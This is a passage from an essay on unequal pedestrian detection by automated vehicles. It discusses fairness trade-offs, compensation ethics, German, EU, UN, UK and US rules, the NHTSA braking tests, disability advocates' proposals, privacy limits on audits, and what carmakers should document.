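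Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead of equal ones. For example, a regulator could require a detector to find at least 90% of the people in every group. A company couldn't meet that requirement by missing more adults. But a detector that missed 1% of adults and 10% of children would pass, so it seems sensible to also require the company to reduce the remaining gap whenever it can do so at reasonable cost.

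### When fairness costs accuracy

Li and colleagues use their comparison of detection by day and by night to challenge the common belief that fairer software must be less accurate. The detectors did better by day for both children and adults, so both groups can gain together, although it is uncertain whether the gap between them narrowed.

The comparison also doesn't test the usual claim about what happens when a team makes a system fairer using the same information, because daylight gives the detector more information. Li and colleagues suggest adjusting the brightness and contrast of images in software but didn't test this. It might help a detector use what is in the image, but it can't restore detail that the camera never recorded.

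Cofone (2025) argues in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, because "accuracy" always means accuracy at predicting some chosen variable, which may be biased. A hiring tool that accurately identifies people who resemble current employees may be bad at finding people who would do the job well. This argument is weaker for a car's detector, since somebody either is or isn't standing in the road, but it still applies to the labels, which may be biased.

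Suppose annotators mark 1,000 people in a set of test images and overlook 50 half-hidden children. Two detectors each find 900 of the marked people and make 100 false alarms, but one also finds 40 of the overlooked children. The test counts those 40 as false alarms because the annotators didn't mark them, so the safer detector looks less accurate, with 87% of its reports counted as correct compared with 90% for the other.

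A team does face a trade-off once it has run out of such improvements and can only divide up the remaining errors. In the earlier two-group example, capping each group's miss rate raised total harm. Before accepting a company's claim that fairness would reduce accuracy too much, a regulator should ask whether the company could have changed the data, the sensors or the speed.

### Drawing lots

A lottery can sometimes spread a remaining disadvantage more fairly. Jain, Creel and Wilson argue for lotteries when algorithms allocate scarce goods and people's claims to those goods are uncertain. Suppose a housing charity has one accessible flat, and its software scores two applicants' need at 0.71 and 0.69. The scores are too imprecise to show who needs the flat more. If every charity in the city uses the same software, the second applicant may lose every time, whereas a lottery would give both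 applicants a chance.

Emergency braking is different because a car can usually brake for everyone it might hit. Suppose a report has a score of 0.5, and we count the harm of a false alarm as 1 and the harm of a miss as 20. The expected harm is then 0.5 if the car brakes, 10 if it ignores the report, and 5.25 if it decides by coin toss. A coin toss might treat children and adults equally, but it would put both in more danger than braking every time. Random decisions would also make it harder for investigators to reproduce a crash.

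A car might still choose at random when it must pass closer to one of two people and the expected harm is the same either way. If it always moved left, the risk would build up for whoever regularly walks on that side. A city could also draw lots to decide which of several equally dangerous crossings gets new lights first, because its budget, like the charity's flat, is scarce.

### What the injured person is owed

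None of these remedies will prevent every collision. Endörfer asks what people are owed when a useful but risky activity injures them through no fault of their own. In his example, Jeb, an Amish farmer who gains nothing from air travel, loses an arm when debris falls from a plane. Ten million people live under flight paths, as he does, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being hit. Fully compensating him would cost $500,000.

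Suppose one policy pays $500,000 to each person who is hit, while another pays 50 cents in advance to everyone at risk and nothing more to those who are hit. Before anyone is hit, both policies are worth an average of 50 cents per person, so an ex ante contractualist who assumes that people care only about averages has no reason to prefer the first. If the advance payment rose to $1, this contractualist would favour the second policy, and Jeb, one of the people hit, would receive only $1 for the harm to his arm. Endörfer calls this callous. An ex post contractualist considers how Jeb ends up, and so supports paying him the $500,000.

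Defenders of the ex ante view can answer that people are risk averse and would rather be insured. Endörfer replies that people would still choose a large enough advance payment, such as $10,000, and that many people could share the cost. This reply seems inadequate because each person's share could still be high. Paying $10,000 to each of ten million people would cost $100 billion, or $1,000 for each of a hundred million passengers. Compensating the ten expected victims would cost each passenger five cents. A passenger could reasonably object on her own behalf to paying the difference. But if people at risk would accept a few dollars, Endörfer's objection stands.

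Paying victims afterwards has another advantage when perception is unequal, because nobody needs to know who was at greater risk. In the invented town where wheelchair users have a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000, a fair advance payment based on the same $500,000 would be $250 a year for each of them. If the town knew only the average risk of 1 in 100,000, it would pay them each $5 a year.

Compensation also makes the ex post view less restrictive. On Endörfer's account, that view can permit a risky activity if victims receive enough to make up for their injuries and the cost to those who pay isn't excessive. Money can't make up for death, but he thinks that when the complaints on each side are equally serious, the number of people on each side can then decide the matter. For instance, ambulances may ignore ordinary traffic rules if this saves more people than it kills. The same reasoning would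 support driverless cars that kill fewer people than human drivers do, although not every contractualist accepts that reasoning.

Paying compensation still doesn't entitle a company to leave a safety gap it could easily have closed. Endörfer cites Yunmeng Cai's argument that people may reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit was available at lower risk. He adds that compensation doesn't make discriminatory conduct acceptable. If an affordable change to the detector would have protected a wheelchair user, the company owed her that change before the collision, and she still has a complaint even if it pays her afterwards.

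## Meeting legal duties and safety tests

A company has to satisfy the law before its cars can use public roads, even if it is willing to pay for injuries. Most of the rules either restrict how a car may choose between people it has detected or require the vehicle as a whole to be safe. Few address whether a car detects some groups of people less well than others.

| Rule | What it governs | Status in December 2026 |
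|---|---|---|
| German ethics code (2017) | Deliberate weighing of people | Not binding |
| German Road Traffic Act, section 1e (2021) | Deliberate weighing of people | In force |
| Report of the European Commission's expert group (2020) | Risk to each category of road user | Advice only |
| EU approval rules for automated vehicles (2022) | Deliberate weighing, and the safety of the whole vehicle | In force |
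| UN regulation on automated driving | Safety of the whole vehicle, so detection only indirectly | Countries may object until early 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Data and accuracy, but only indirectly for cars | Main duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and draft principles | Overall safety, and increases in risk to any group | Principles due before Parliament in 2027 |
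| US rule on automatic emergency braking | Detection and braking, using dummies | Compliance due in September 2029, with a proposed delay to 2031 |

### Bans on weighing people

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister published twenty rules for automated driving. For unavoidable accidents, the ninth rule bans any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also bans offsetting victims against each other, though it allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries. Like Hübner and White, the commission held that people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

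Germany put part of this code into its Road Traffic Act in 2021. Driverless vehicles must have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the vehicle can't avoid endangering one person or another, the system must not weight them by personal characteristics. The EU's 2022 approval rules contain a similar ban and also prohibit cars from prioritizing their occupants' lives over those of people outside.

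These laws would forbid a planner that counted harm to anyone over seventy at half weight. It's much less clear whether they forbid one that multiplies harm by a confidence score. As the calibrated detector example showed, such a planner can give real children less weight than real adults without using anyone's age. A court might decide that a company that knows about this gap and leaves it in place is weighting people by age, but the wording of the German law better fits planners deliberately designed to do so.

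A company might worry that the ban prevents it from helping children. If the scores for child-sized reports are too low, correcting them should be lawful, since this makes a probability accurate and doesn't value anyone's life more highly. Raising accurate scores to compensate for poor information is closer to what the law forbids. But the ban covers only unavoidable danger to life, so a car can still slow down outside a school.

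In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), the European Commission's expert group recommended that no category of road user should face more risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. It also accepted that these vehicles may have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as other people. This is compatible with the German ban if the different treatment equalises protection and doesn't rank lives. However, the group's examples of categories are mostly ways of travelling, so a comparison by category could overlook a higher risk to wheelchair users.

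### Proving that the whole vehicle is safe

The EU's approval rules suggest a limit of about one death per ten million hours of operation, which a fleet could meet even if everyone it killed used a wheelchair. An older rule, UN Regulation No. 157, does test detection. Cars that steer themselves within a lane must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h, a walking pace that is slower than many children run.

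The UN's vehicle standards forum approved much broader rules for driverless systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. A parallel set of UN rules requires simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring after the cars go into service, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The regulation isn't yet binding, and countries have six months to object to it under a notice from the United Nations (2026).

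The regulation requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. If the standard is applied to everyone together, a system can meet it despite a large gap in safety between groups. But a safety case has no fixed list of evidence, so an approval authority could ask a manufacturer to show separately how early its cars detect wheelchair users.

Great Britain comes closer to regulating how risk is distributed. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must publish safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall. The Department for Transport published ten draft principles in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). None bans weighing people by personal traits. Under the sixth, vehicles would improve safety for everyone, "avoiding any disproportionate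 increase in risk to any group of road users". The seventh calls for consideration towards people at particular risk, including children, older adults and disabled people. The consultation closed in September 2026, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final principles to reach Parliament in 2027.

The draft doesn't define "disproportionate", and it is unclear what an "increase" should be measured against. The driverless cars in an earlier invented example would comply if compared with human drivers, because they made every group safer, even though wheelchair users still faced five times the risk that other pedestrians did. They might not comply if the regulator compared them with the same cars using a better-trained detector.

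The department decided against a numerical safety target, partly because early deployments will be too small to produce statistically significant results. The sample for any single group of road users will be even smaller. The department plans instead to assess how vehicles behave before it authorises them. This could work well for small groups, because an examiner can test a vehicle many times on a track with a dummy in a wheelchair rather than wait for injury data.

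### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act deals with unequal performance more directly than any of the vehicle rules. For systems it classes as high-risk, Article 10 requires training and test data that adequately represent the people concerned. Developers must also look for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the technical documentation must cover accuracy for specific groups of people.

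These duties apply directly to many face-recognition systems. For cars, the Act mainly requires the European Commission to take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules. The Act therefore may not yet require carmakers to measure miss rates by group, though it would be sensible for them to prepare for rules that do.

An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026) also postponed the duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

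### The US braking tests

The US rule is the most specific about detection. It requires nearly all new cars and light trucks, most of which have human drivers, to brake automatically for pedestrians and vehicles ahead. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, issued it in 2024 as *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*.

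The tests use two pedestrian dummies, one the size of an average man and the other the size of a child aged six or seven. In every test, the car must avoid touching the dummy without help from the driver. The last column shows how six cars from model year 2023 did in NHTSA's own trials in the dark.

| Scenario | Light | Car's speed | Cars that passed in the dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right | Day and dark | 10–60 km/h | 5 with high beams, 4 with low |
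| Child running out from behind two parked cars | Day | 10–50 km/h | Not part of the dark tests |
| Adult running from the left | Day | 10–60 km/h | Not part of the dark tests |
| Adult standing in the car's path | Day and dark | 10–55 km/h | 6 with high beams, 3 with low |
| Adult walking along the car's path | Day and dark | 10–65 km/h | 4 with high beams, 1 with low |

Daylight means at least 2,000 lux, about as bright as an overcast day, and darkness means no more than 0.2 lux, roughly moonlight. The dark tests matter because 77% of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. But the tests exclude driving towards a low sun, one common cause of random misses, because glare makes results hard to repeat.

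The child dummy appears only by day and only from behind parked cars, so the rule does not test detection of children at night, when the detectors in Li and colleagues' audit missed them most often. Several organisations asked for the child dummy and a female dummy in every test. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, supported using the child dummy only by day and said that the adult male and child dummies gave a reasonable assessment across a broad range of sizes. NHTSA replied that it lacked the research to add a female dummy or to use the child dummy more widely. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) had told the agency that there was no evidence that current systems were tuned only to the adult male dummy.

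On skin tone, NHTSA agreed that sensors should detect people of every complexion, and the dummy's skin may be any colour from very dark to very light. However, the dummy wears a long-sleeved black shirt, long blue trousers and black shoes, so little skin shows. The regulator didn't require separate tests with dark and light skin, and noted that nobody had supplied data showing that current systems fail to detect a wide range of skin tones. That reasoning puts the burden of proof on people who can't easily test cars, when the regulator could have found out cheaply through comparative tests.

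Even a pass is limited evidence. If a car avoids a dummy in five runs out of five, its true failure rate in those conditions could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Repeating the test with the same dummy can't show whether the car would detect someone of a different shape.

The rule also has two tests for false alarms. A car must not brake noticeably for a steel plate in the road or when it passes between two parked cars. NHTSA admits that these tests are far from comprehensive, but it can also treat frequent needless braking as a safety defect. Carmakers therefore have a legal reason to set the detection threshold high enough to avoid false alarms. No test in the rule would show whether that threshold also makes the car miss wheelchair users.

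### Who would bear a delay

Carmakers have opposed the rule since 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the Alliance challenged it in court in January 2025 and that the case has been on hold since that February while the government reviews the rule. Large manufacturers must still comply by 1 September 2029, and small ones a year later. Despite its title, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (24 November 2026) only proposed moving these dates to 2031 and 2032. In NHTSA's early tests, 2025 models still struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in low light.

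The proposed delay would mostly affect people outside the car. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the rule would save 362 lives over the lifetime of each year's new vehicles, 238 of them pedestrians. A two-year delay could therefore lead to up to about 480 more pedestrian deaths, though the real number would be lower because many carmakers will improve their brakes before they have to. The argument for waiting is that immature systems may brake needlessly and endanger the people behind, and NHTSA is asking for data on this. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that finds the delay "particularly confounding" while the government is speeding up the deployment of driverless cars.

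Buyers will also have to wait longer for consumer ratings that include pedestrian braking, because NHTSA (2025) postponed the change from the 2026 model year to 2027.

### Whom the brakes miss

Tests by insurers and motoring organisations have found gaps that the official rules don't cover. According to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), cars with pedestrian braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, but there was no difference on unlit roads at night, so people walking there did not benefit.

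Reflective clothing can make this worse. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three cars at night with a dummy, varying its clothing and the street lighting. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) concludes that clothing that helps drivers notice pedestrians may hide them from automatic brakes. The cars' performance differed widely. Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025) reports that the Subaru stopped in time in every run but one, in which the dummy wore reflective strips. The Mazda slowed less as the lighting got brighter when the dummy wore white. The Subaru's results suggest that carmakers could avoid most of these failures with existing technology.

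This comes close to a systematic miss for road workers, whose jobs often require reflective clothing. It also weakens the argument that pedestrians should make themselves easier to detect. Someone who wears a reflective vest has taken reasonable care by any ordinary standard, but the vest may put them in more danger from some cars.

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motorists' organisation, tested four cars in 2019. At 20 mph they avoided an adult dummy 40% of the time and a child dummy 11% of the time, according to AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019). The child dummy ran out from between parked cars, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of being small from that of being hidden. The child test in the US rule has the same limitation. The share of night-time collisions avoided in AAA's tests rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025, according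 to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. High-visibility clothing had mixed effects, from better avoidance to a complete failure to detect the dummy.

### What disability advocates have proposed

The American Foundation for the Blind asked NHTSA to use the most inclusive dummies it could, to reduce deaths among disabled people, women, short adults and cyclists. Other commenters proposed dummies with wheelchairs, walkers, motorised scooters or canes. NHTSA replied that such dummies need more development, research and testing, but that it would monitor progress and might include them later. It did not include a test for cyclists either. In Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule But It's Not Strong Enough, Advocates Warn* (2023), the League of American Bicyclists called the proposed rule another example of cyclists being excluded from vehicle safety testing.

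NHTSA's concern about standards is reasonable, because a legal test must give the same result in different laboratories, and a wheelchair's metal frame reflects radar differently from a body. But a test can be useful without deciding whether a car is legal. NHTSA could test cars with an unofficial wheelchair dummy and publish the results, which would also produce the research it says is missing.

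The variety of tests matters as much as their number. Jutta Treviranus, who directs an inclusive design centre in Toronto, has described testing decision models for automated vehicles on footage of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The models would have kept driving and hit her. After developers trained them on more images of wheelchair users, they made the same mistake with greater confidence, perhaps because they had learned which way wheelchairs usually move. This is an anecdote about early models, but it shows why testing with a single wheelchair dummy that always rolls forwards would be inadequate.

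### When privacy rules hinder an audit

An auditor has to know who belongs to which group to find a gap in detection. European data protection law gives special protection to information about health and ethnic origin, which can include a record that an identifiable person uses a wheelchair or has dark skin. A company might therefore avoid labelling such traits, which would hide any difference in miss rates between groups. It might even present its lack of data as proof of fairness under a ban on weighing people by personal traits.

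The AI Act already allowed developers of high-risk systems to process such data, with safeguards, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendments extend the legal basis for some of this work, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It's uncertain how far carmakers can rely on this, since most of the Act doesn't apply to vehicles directly.

Disabled people have good reason to want privacy too. In a small town, a fleet's recordings could reveal where the only person with a certain type of wheelchair goes every day. But a company can run an audit without tracking that person. It can pay volunteers to cross a closed track, or have annotators label short clips, keep only the totals and delete the labels. With these methods available, companies can't easily use privacy as an excuse for not testing at all.

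### What a developer should document

No rule described here requires a carmaker to publish enough for an outsider to check how its cars distribute risk. A safety case would be a natural place for the evidence. The regulator, or an auditor it trusts, should also be able to rerun the tests on recordings the company didn't choose. The developer should document:

- **Thresholds:** the detection threshold for each sensor and condition, and what the car does with reports that fall below it.
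- **Detection by group:** miss rates at those thresholds and the distance at which the tracker first confirmed each person, in daylight and darkness, with the number of different people behind every figure.
- **Untested groups:** which groups the company left out, and why.
- **Calibration:** how often reports at each score are right, sorted by features the software can observe, such as height.
- **Planning:** the weights the planner gives to different harms, its maximum acceptable risk, and how a low confidence score changes the room it leaves.
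- **Exposure and injuries:** estimated encounters, near misses and injuries for each group, how the company counted people its software missed, and which human drivers it used for comparison.
- **Known gaps:** when the company discovered each one, which remedies it considered, what they would have cost, and why it rejected any of them.
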